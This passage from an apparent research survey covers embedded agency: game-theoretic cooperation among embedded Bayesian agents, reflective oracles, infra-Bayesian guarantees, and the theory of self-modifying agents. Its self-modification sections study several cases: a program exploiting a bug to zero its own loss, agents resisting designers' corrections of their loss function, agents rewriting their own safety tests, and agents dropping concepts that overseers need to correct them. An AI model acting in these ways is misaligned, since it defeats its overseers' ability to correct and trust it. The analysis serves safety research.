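Suppose a tenth of the policies would always defect in this situation, and half of the others would cooperate in the first round, half of the rest in the second, and so on. With α = 0.2, the two agents behave as follows.

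| Rounds of mutual defection so far | mₖ | Probability that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | defect |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | cooperate |

From the fourth round on, they always cooperate. If α were 0.05, they would never cooperate, because mₖ stays above 0.1 and the probability of a copy never exceeds about 0.34. In this example, cooperation requires an α above about 0.09.

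Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior favours a high α. If a policy takes 100 bits to describe, two copies of it take little more than 100 bits, while two unrelated 100-bit policies take 200. This supports giving copies some weight, though real agents are more likely to be partly similar than identical.

The resulting behaviour is close to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each player's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs give the correct probability for every history that the players' policies can produce. In the ε-version, the probabilities may be off by up to ε. The main theorem is that embedded Bayesian agents in a repeated game reach an ε-equilibrium if their priors contain a grain of truth about the whole universe, themselves included, and give every action a positive probability.

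In an exact equilibrium where both twins always cooperate, defection has probability zero, so their experience can't show what would happen if they defected. The definition therefore uses a sequence of beliefs in which defection has smaller and smaller probabilities. If the twins defect only together in these beliefs, each expects defecting to lower its payoff by 2/3 of a unit, and cooperating is best. But the sequence could equally have each agent expecting to defect alone. It would still approach certain cooperation, yet each agent would prefer to defect. Whether cooperating is best therefore depends on what the twins believe would happen if they defected.

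### What depends on evidential reasoning

The accuracy of the agents' forecasts follows from the grain of truth and doesn't depend on evidential decision theory. Hypotheses about similarity can help an agent forecast no matter how it then chooses to act. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, on average over the agent's prior, predictions that use the connection between the agent and its surroundings are never worse than those that ignore it. A causal decision theorist could accept all these predictions about its twin and still defect.

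The twins' reason for cooperating depends on a link between each agent's beliefs about itself and its beliefs about others. If these beliefs are independent, embedded agents behave just like Kalai and Lehrer's players and approach ordinary Nash equilibria, which means defecting in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

Ordinary Bayesian agents can reach the same behaviour with a false causal hypothesis. If they don't assume that the players move independently, and they give a weight of α to an environment that copies their current action, they start to cooperate under the same condition as the embedded agents. They do so because they think that cooperating makes the other player cooperate, whereas the embedded agents have a true hypothesis about why their moves agree. The ordinary agents would also need a separate reason to take a copying environment seriously.

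### The need for a shared oracle

Kosoy objects that reflective oracles require all the agents to use the same one. Suppose Ann and Bob drive towards each other and crash unless both keep left or both keep right, two equally good equilibria. One reflective oracle outputs that left is better for both drivers, and another outputs that right is better. Both oracles satisfy all the rules. If Ann uses the first and Bob the second, each is certain of what the other will do, and both are wrong. A shared oracle therefore provides some of the coordination that one might have hoped to explain by learning.

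Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of the same culture or for parts of one mind. They also note that an agent can use the oracle in its own reasoning even if nothing else in the world does, since the class contains all ordinary computable environments. Agents could perhaps also agree to approximate the oracle with the same search program, but that is also a convention, and different agents might stop the search at different stages.

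Computation is a further obstacle, because the oracle lets an agent be in its own hypothesis class only by answering questions that no program can answer. A real computer can approximate the oracle, and the approximations converge, but the agent can't tell when they are good enough to use. A faster substitute would still have to find equilibria, which complexity theorists expect to be intractable for large games in the worst case. The solution therefore shows that agents can hold true models of each other without contradiction, but not that agents of limited size can do so.

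Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about a single mixture of all programs that can consult the oracle, such as whether the mixture gives a probability above p that the next bit is 1. They prove such an oracle exists. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never stop. But agents that use the inductor must share a prior as well as the oracle, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, which rules out planning over an infinite future.

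### Leaving the other player partly unmodelled

An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a complete model of the other player, so it doesn't need a shared oracle. In matching pennies, Ann's law might include only the rules of the game and the assumption that Bob can't foresee her coin tosses. She can then guarantee an expected loss of at most 1/2 a round against any opponent by tossing a fair coin. If her hypothesis class also includes the law that Bob plays heads at least 60 per cent of the time, and that law is true, she can learn to play heads, which limits her expected loss to at most 0.4 a round.

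In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, these guarantees give both players what they would get in equilibrium, and neither needs to know how the other learns. Suppose Ann's and Bob's losses add up to 1 in each round, and both learn to lose no more than 1/2 a round on average. Then neither can do much better than 1/2, which is what each would lose in equilibrium.

When the players' interests partly coincide, the outcomes they can guarantee individually may be much worse than what they could achieve together. If each driver's law leaves the other's choice completely open, the best either can guarantee is a crash probability of 1/2, again by tossing a coin. If both do this, they crash half the time, though either convention would prevent every crash. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting provides the only guarantee against an unrestricted opponent, a loss of 2/3.

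More informative laws can help. Suppose Ann also considers the law that Bob plays tit-for-tat. She can cooperate until he departs from it and defect from then on. If the law is true, she loses only 1/3 a round, and if it isn't, she has at most one bad round. Two agents with this policy cooperate forever. But if Bob defects once at the start to see what happens, Ann concludes that he isn't playing tit-for-tat and never cooperates again. Bob's best reply is then to defect as well, and once he does, both lose 2/3 a round. Ann still has almost no regret, because the tit-for-tat law was false and she gets what the unrestricted law guarantees. Bob has no regret against the unrestricted law either, so by the theory's standard neither of them has failed.

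## What follows for an agent that can change itself?

An agent that can rewrite its own code also has to predict the learner it would become. The new version may choose differently, pursue other goals or consider other hypotheses. Kosoy said on AXRP that self-improvement leads very quickly to non-realizability, because the agent then has to reason about itself. The best-known theorem about self-modification is more reassuring, but its assumptions largely exclude this difficulty.

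### Three ways to judge a changed self

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models self-modification as part of an action. At every step, the agent chooses both what to do in the world and which policy will choose its next action. To remain unchanged, it chooses its current policy again. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next loss function, and its next policy is whichever is best by that function. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification. A learner that revises its estimates as data come in is still following one policy, because a policy already specifies what to do after every history.

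One of their examples is a chess program that submits its moves through a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it submit a command to replace its loss function with one that is always zero. Suppose the program now averages a loss of 0.4 per game, and after the command it would play arbitrary moves and lose every game, for a loss of 1. Whether it submits the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

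| Type of agent | Loss function it applies | Policy it expects to follow | Expected loss without the command | Expected loss with the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the future one | present or future | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ignorant | the present one | present | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Realistic | the present one | future | 0.4 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent submits the command. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that the command would change how it plays, so it is indifferent and might submit the command by accident. The realistic agent doesn't modify itself.

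Everitt and colleagues prove that this holds in general for realistic agents. If the first policy minimises the realistic expected loss, then every later policy also acts optimally by the original loss function in every situation the agent actually reaches. The proof goes one step at a time. A successor that would act worse than the present policy after some observation has a strictly higher expected loss, because the agent gives every observation a positive probability. The agent therefore doesn't choose it, and the same reasoning then applies to the successor it does choose.

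Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave an earlier result for agents that change themselves only for a strict improvement. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. These agents may still rewrite themselves, for example to make the same decisions faster, but not in ways they expect to be harmful.

Realistic agents have drawbacks too. If the designers made a mistake in the loss function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct the mistake. It may also stop exploring. Thompson sampling lets players in unknown games find good responses, but it usually raises the loss the agent expects, so a realistic agent may remove Thompson sampling from its code.

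### Where the theorem needs correct beliefs

The theorem measures performance by the agent's own beliefs, so it rules out only changes that the agent considers harmful. The instructor who overlooked regression to the mean would adopt a permanent rule of criticising most performances, even though honest feedback would do better.

The agent must also know how each modification would affect its later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues name this as the next assumption to relax. It is hard to satisfy, particularly if the new version is more capable than the old.

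Finally, they assume that observations depend on what the agent does but not on how it has modified itself. This fails when somebody reads the agent's code. Suppose a causal decision theorist learns that Omega will inspect its code tomorrow and then fill the boxes for Newcomb's problem. If Omega is reliable, the agent can greatly raise its expected winnings by rewriting itself today to take one box. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) counts this against causal decision theory, since a theory that recommends replacing itself is in some sense inconsistent.

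### Which mistakes grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to the theorem when the agent is slightly imperfect in one of four ways: it makes imperfect choices, has a slightly wrong loss function, has slightly wrong beliefs or is too impatient. For each, they bounded how much more than the best policy the agent can lose from some later step onwards. The figures below scale their bounds so that the largest possible loss is 1.

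The damage can grow over time only if the agent's choices are imperfect. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and that the agent's expected total loss at the start is within 0.01 of the lowest possible. After n steps of possible self-modification, its extra loss from then on can be as high as 0.01/0.99ⁿ, which is 0.027 after 100 steps, 0.10 after 230 and the maximum of 1 after 459.

The growth comes from discounting. At the start, everything after the first 459 steps carries less than 1 per cent of the total weight. An agent with a tolerance of 0.01 may therefore install a successor that works perfectly for 459 steps and then does as badly as possible forever. An agent that can't modify itself, and whose choices stay within 0.01 of the best at every step, can't deteriorate in this way. More impatient agents can deteriorate faster. With γ = 0.9, the loss can reach its maximum after 44 steps.

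The agent has still lost only 0.01 by its own discounted standard. The result matters if the designers care about the distant future and used discounting only to make planning manageable. It is also a worst case, and most small errors of judgement wouldn't produce a successor that breaks down later.

The other three imperfections don't get worse with time as long as the agent makes perfect choices by its own beliefs and goals. It then prefers successors that act as it would, so each version repeats the same mistakes without adding to them. But the constant loss can be large:

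- If the agent misjudges the loss at each step by up to 0.01, the total extra loss is at most 0.02.
- If the agent uses γ = 0.99 when the right value is 0.999, it can lose about 0.87. It gives the first 69 steps as much weight as everything afterwards, so it might accept a policy that does well for 69 steps and badly ever after. At the right discount, those 69 steps carry only 7 per cent of the weight.
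- If the agent's probabilities are wrong by up to ε at each step, the bound is 2γε/(1 − γ + γε). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.995.

An error of one percentage point in the agent's forecasts is therefore enough to make the guarantee almost useless. Tětek and colleagues show that the real loss can be at least half as large as the bound, so the problem isn't just a loose bound. To bring the bound down to 0.02, the forecasts would have to be accurate to a hundredth of a percentage point. The bound is worse for more patient agents, because errors accumulate over a longer future.

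The condition on beliefs is also much stronger than a learner without the true hypothesis can expect to meet, because the forecasts must be nearly right after every history and action, including actions the agent never takes. Even a grain of truth guarantees accurate forecasts only along the agent's actual history, and rewriting itself may take the agent into situations it has never seen. Tětek and colleagues show that self-modification doesn't amplify errors in beliefs if those errors stay small everywhere.

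### The Löbian obstacle

An agent might try to avoid all errors by taking an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. Suppose it wants to build a successor that uses the same rule and the same formal system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* that the obvious way to set this up fails. They called this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

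The agent can't work out every action of its successor in advance, so it needs a general argument that those actions will be safe. It knows that the successor will press a button only after proving in T that pressing it is safe. To conclude that the press will be safe, the agent needs the step "if T proves that pressing the button is safe, then pressing it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove a sentence of the form "if T proves S, then S" only if T can prove S. The agent can therefore trust its successor's proof about a button only if it could prove for itself that pressing the button is safe.

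The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then S." Assume that T proves "if T proves S, then S".

1. If T proves L, then T can also check that proof, so it proves the sentence "T proves L". Together with L, this gives a proof of S.
2. T is strong enough to carry out step 1 itself. It therefore proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
3. Combining this with the assumption, T proves "if T proves L, then S". But that sentence is L.
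4. So T proves L and, by step 1, it also proves S.

S can be any sentence, including "every button is safe", so a system that declared all its own proofs trustworthy would prove every sentence, true or false.

The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. If we add to T an axiom stating that T's proofs are correct, the stronger system can prove that T's proofs are correct, but not that its own are. An agent that starts with ten layers of such axioms could approve ten generations of successors, each with one layer fewer, and would then have none left. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes a type of environment in which proof-based agents can approve similar successors because they can prove certain convenient facts about it.

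Programmers routinely prove things about particular programs, even though no method works for all programs, so one could object that the obstacle may never matter in practice. This objection is a good one if the successor is a fixed controller whose possible actions can be checked in advance. It is weaker if the successor will find new proofs and act on them, and that ability is much of the reason for building a more capable successor.

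### Trusting choices one can't foresee

Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. A logical inductor, for example, comes to trust its own later beliefs in the long run. Even without this obstacle, an agent needs a reason to trust its successor's choices. Demski and colleagues try to supply one, though they describe their results as mathematical sketches.

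Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns an updateless agent that chooses its entire policy at once. Suppose its expected loss depends only on what it does, not on whether it got there by rewriting itself. Then for every policy that includes a rewrite, another policy without one behaves identically and has the same expected loss, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent has already decided everything, so there is no later decision for it to trust.

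The more interesting theorem is about an agent that chooses one action at a time and doesn't know what it will choose later. Suppose it must choose between two routes tomorrow, and it now expects a loss of 0.2 from the first and 0.6 from the second. It could rewrite itself today to guarantee that it takes the first. If it expects a loss of 0.2 from leaving the choice until tomorrow, the rewrite gains nothing. But if it suspects that tomorrow's calculation may go wrong, and so expects a loss of 0.3 from waiting, it prefers the rewrite.

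The theorem rules out the second case by assumption. The agent has to expect a result at least as good as the best action would give, though it doesn't have to know which action it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is. They also assume that each rewrite fixes only one later action and that the agent's choices don't interfere with each other.

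A follow-up paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, examines what happens if the agent's estimate is slightly off. An error of 0.1 gives the agent an incentive of at most 0.1 to rewrite itself, so the error isn't amplified. The incentive would disappear only if the error shrank to zero as the agent learned, for all possible rewrites at once. Logical induction might provide the learning, but it is hard to combine with updatelessness, because an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything.

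### Enlarging the hypothesis class

An agent that suspects the truth is missing from its hypothesis class might add more hypotheses. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study when this destroys the agent's ability to learn. In their setting, agnostic learning, a class of rules is learnable if, for any margin of error, some number of examples is enough to get within that margin of the best rule in the class, whatever distribution the examples come from.

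The answer depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, each rule labels a number "plus" or "minus" according to the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most d times, and the class of rules of degree at most d has a VC dimension of d + 1. The agent can rewrite itself by raising the degree it allows.

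Suppose that each number is labelled "plus" with probability 0.9, whatever the number is. The best rule is "always plus", which has degree 0 and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. But the agent raises the degree whenever this reduces its errors on the examples it has seen, so it continues until its rule fits every example, with a narrow "minus" region around each number labelled "minus". The results below assume that the rule changes sign halfway between neighbouring examples.

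| Examples | Typical number labelled "minus" | Degree needed, at most | Error on the examples | Error on new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 400 | 0 | 0.18 |

Every rewrite looked like an improvement, but together they almost doubled the agent's error. The best rule stayed in the agent's class throughout, but the agent stopped choosing it. More data doesn't help because the agent uses it to justify a higher degree. If the degree had stayed at 4 or below, the error would have approached 0.10 as the examples accumulated.

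Wang and colleagues prove that learnability survives self-modification if and only if the class of all the rules the agent might ever reach has a finite VC dimension. Keeping each version's class small doesn't guarantee this, since an agent could consider one rule at a time, giving each version a VC dimension of zero, and still be able to reach every possible rule. Wang and colleagues also show that some agents that value a larger class for its own sake will enlarge theirs without limit. The agent in the example cares only about fit, so it stops once its rule fits all the data points, though no single limit on the degree holds for every number of data points.

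To prevent this, they propose that the agent accept a rewrite only if it passes two tests. The new rules must belong to a class of limited VC dimension, fixed in advance. The new version must also do better on separate validation data, by a margin large enough to rule out luck. With high probability, every accepted rewrite then lowers the true error by at least a chosen amount τ. If the initial error is 0.5, the best possible is 0.1 and τ is 0.02, the agent can accept at most 20 rewrites.

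However, the agent also rejects many real improvements. With a VC dimension of 5 and 3,200 validation examples, the margin for luck is about 0.1, leaving out a constant factor. An improvement from 0.18 to 0.10 would fail the test because the difference is only 0.08.

The agent might also rewrite the tests. Wang and colleagues accept that the tests need protection, either from an outside mechanism or from a rule that every change to them must preserve the limit on the VC dimension, but they don't claim to have solved this. Their theorems also require independent data, and an agent that acts differently after a rewrite changes the data it will see. For such agents, the limit may still be sensible, but the guarantee would need a new proof.

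### Losing the ability to learn from corrections

A rewrite can also make the hypothesis class too small. In Bayesian terms, deleting a hypothesis permanently sets its weight to zero. If the agent deletes the only true hypothesis, it loses its grain of truth. A realistic agent may still accept this risk, because deleting a hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 adds at most 0.001 to its expected loss, and the computation saved may be worth more.

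*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) treats this kind of loss as a safety problem in its own right. An agent might drop concepts that it doesn't need for its task but that people would need in order to correct it, or give less and less weight to their feedback. Its behaviour could stay the same throughout, so behavioural tests wouldn't reveal the change. A class that is too large can have a similar effect. If somebody corrected ten labels in the polynomial example, the agent would change its rule only in ten narrow regions.

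The paper supports this mainly with theoretical arguments and a small simulation, and reports no observations of it in deployed systems. However, neural networks are known to lose some of their ability to learn during long training, even without rewriting themselves.

### An irreversible rewrite is a trap

Infra-Bayesian laws don't protect an agent from traps, and in the theory an irreversible self-rewrite is a trap like any other. After the rewrite, we can count the new version of the agent as part of the environment, and what the original agent would have done no longer makes any difference.

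Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent can guarantee a loss of 0.5 per step if it stays as it is. It considers two laws about what happens if it permanently rewrites itself. Under the first, the new version's loss is at most 0.1 per step. Under the second, anything may happen, so the worst-case loss is 1 per step. If the agent rewrites itself at the start with probability p, its regret is 0.4(1 − p) under the first law and 0.5p under the second. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 4/9, where both are about 0.22. Waiting doesn't help because the agent learns nothing about the new version until it makes the change. Since the regret doesn't shrink as the agent becomes more patient either, the class isn't learnable, even if one of the laws is true.

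If the agent can undo the rewrite, the problem becomes an infra-bandit with two actions. The agent tries the new version, goes back if its average loss rises clearly above 0.1, and has negligible regret if it is patient. This works only if the new version's mistakes are reversible and something still switches it back when necessary. In an ordinary bandit, the agent that tries a bad action also decides when to stop. After a rewrite, the new version may make that decision, and it might measure losses differently. A switch that the new version can't change would solve this part of the problem.

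Even a reliable switch is useless if it expires before the harm appears. A new version might behave well for a million steps and then fail, like the successors Tětek and colleagues allow for. Demski and colleagues raise a related problem. An agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time, so it can't learn how good the change is. They therefore suspect that realistic theorems will always need some limit on self-modification.

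### Learning about programs before using them

Some of what an agent needs to know about a rewrite is mathematical, such as what a given program outputs on a given input. This doesn't depend on the outside world, and the agent can find it out by running the program. Kosoy argues that an agent with ample computing power can learn about computations this way without falling into traps, as long as running a program has no side effects.

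Kosoy's metacognitive agents can run programs on an internal computer, the "envelope", as well as act in the world. Suppose a safe opens with a four-digit code, and the agent knows which slow program produces the code but not the code itself. If the agent's law leaves the program's output open, every fixed guess fails in the worst case. But if the agent runs the program and enters the result, the safe opens whatever the output is. An agent that can run programs may therefore guarantee a lower loss under the same law.

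Kosoy proposes measuring regret against what an agent can guarantee with such help. This standard is stronger than the usual infra-Bayesian one with the usual kinds of laws. A still stronger standard is typically infeasible and leads to agents like AIXI. Unusual laws could in principle express the new standard within the existing theory, but Kosoy doubts anyone would have guessed their form without first thinking about metacognitive agents.

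This suggests that an agent should test a new version of itself on many inputs before installing it. The tests show only what the new version does on those inputs, so the agent may miss inputs on which it fails and still won't know how the world will respond to it.

Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* is a more radical proposal that removes the fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. A hypothesis describes the possible states of the physical world together with the possible results of computations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the world is running. The agent can then look for itself in the world by checking where its own program is running.

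If a screen shows 0 and a program's output is also 0, the screen may be showing the program's output, or it may have shown 0 whatever the output was. An agent that is certain of the output can't tell these cases apart, because both predict the same screen. If the agent is uncertain about the output, the cases differ, because in the first the screen would have shown 1 if the output had been 1. This is why the theory needs Knightian uncertainty about computations. With ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform more or less implies that every program is always running.

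In the theory, a successor is just one more program that the world may or may not be running, and the agent can in principle reason about it in the same terms as about itself. Kosoy and Appel have proved theorems about the mathematics of the framework, but so far there are only proposals for what it should mean for a physicalist agent to learn. Kosoy has sketched an agent that learns about computations in a training phase before acting in the world. No theorem yet shows that such an agent would accept good rewrites and reject bad ones.

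Kosoy considers the strongest objection to be the monotonicity principle, which roughly means that an agent can't object to a computation merely because the world is running it. Most people would object to a detailed simulation of someone in agony, even if it had no other effects. A year after the original post, Kosoy wrote that every known solution required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion. The same difficulty affects a proposal in Kosoy's overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) for AI systems that reliably learn a user's values and act on them. This is because the proposal builds on physicalism, and the user's values may include such objections.
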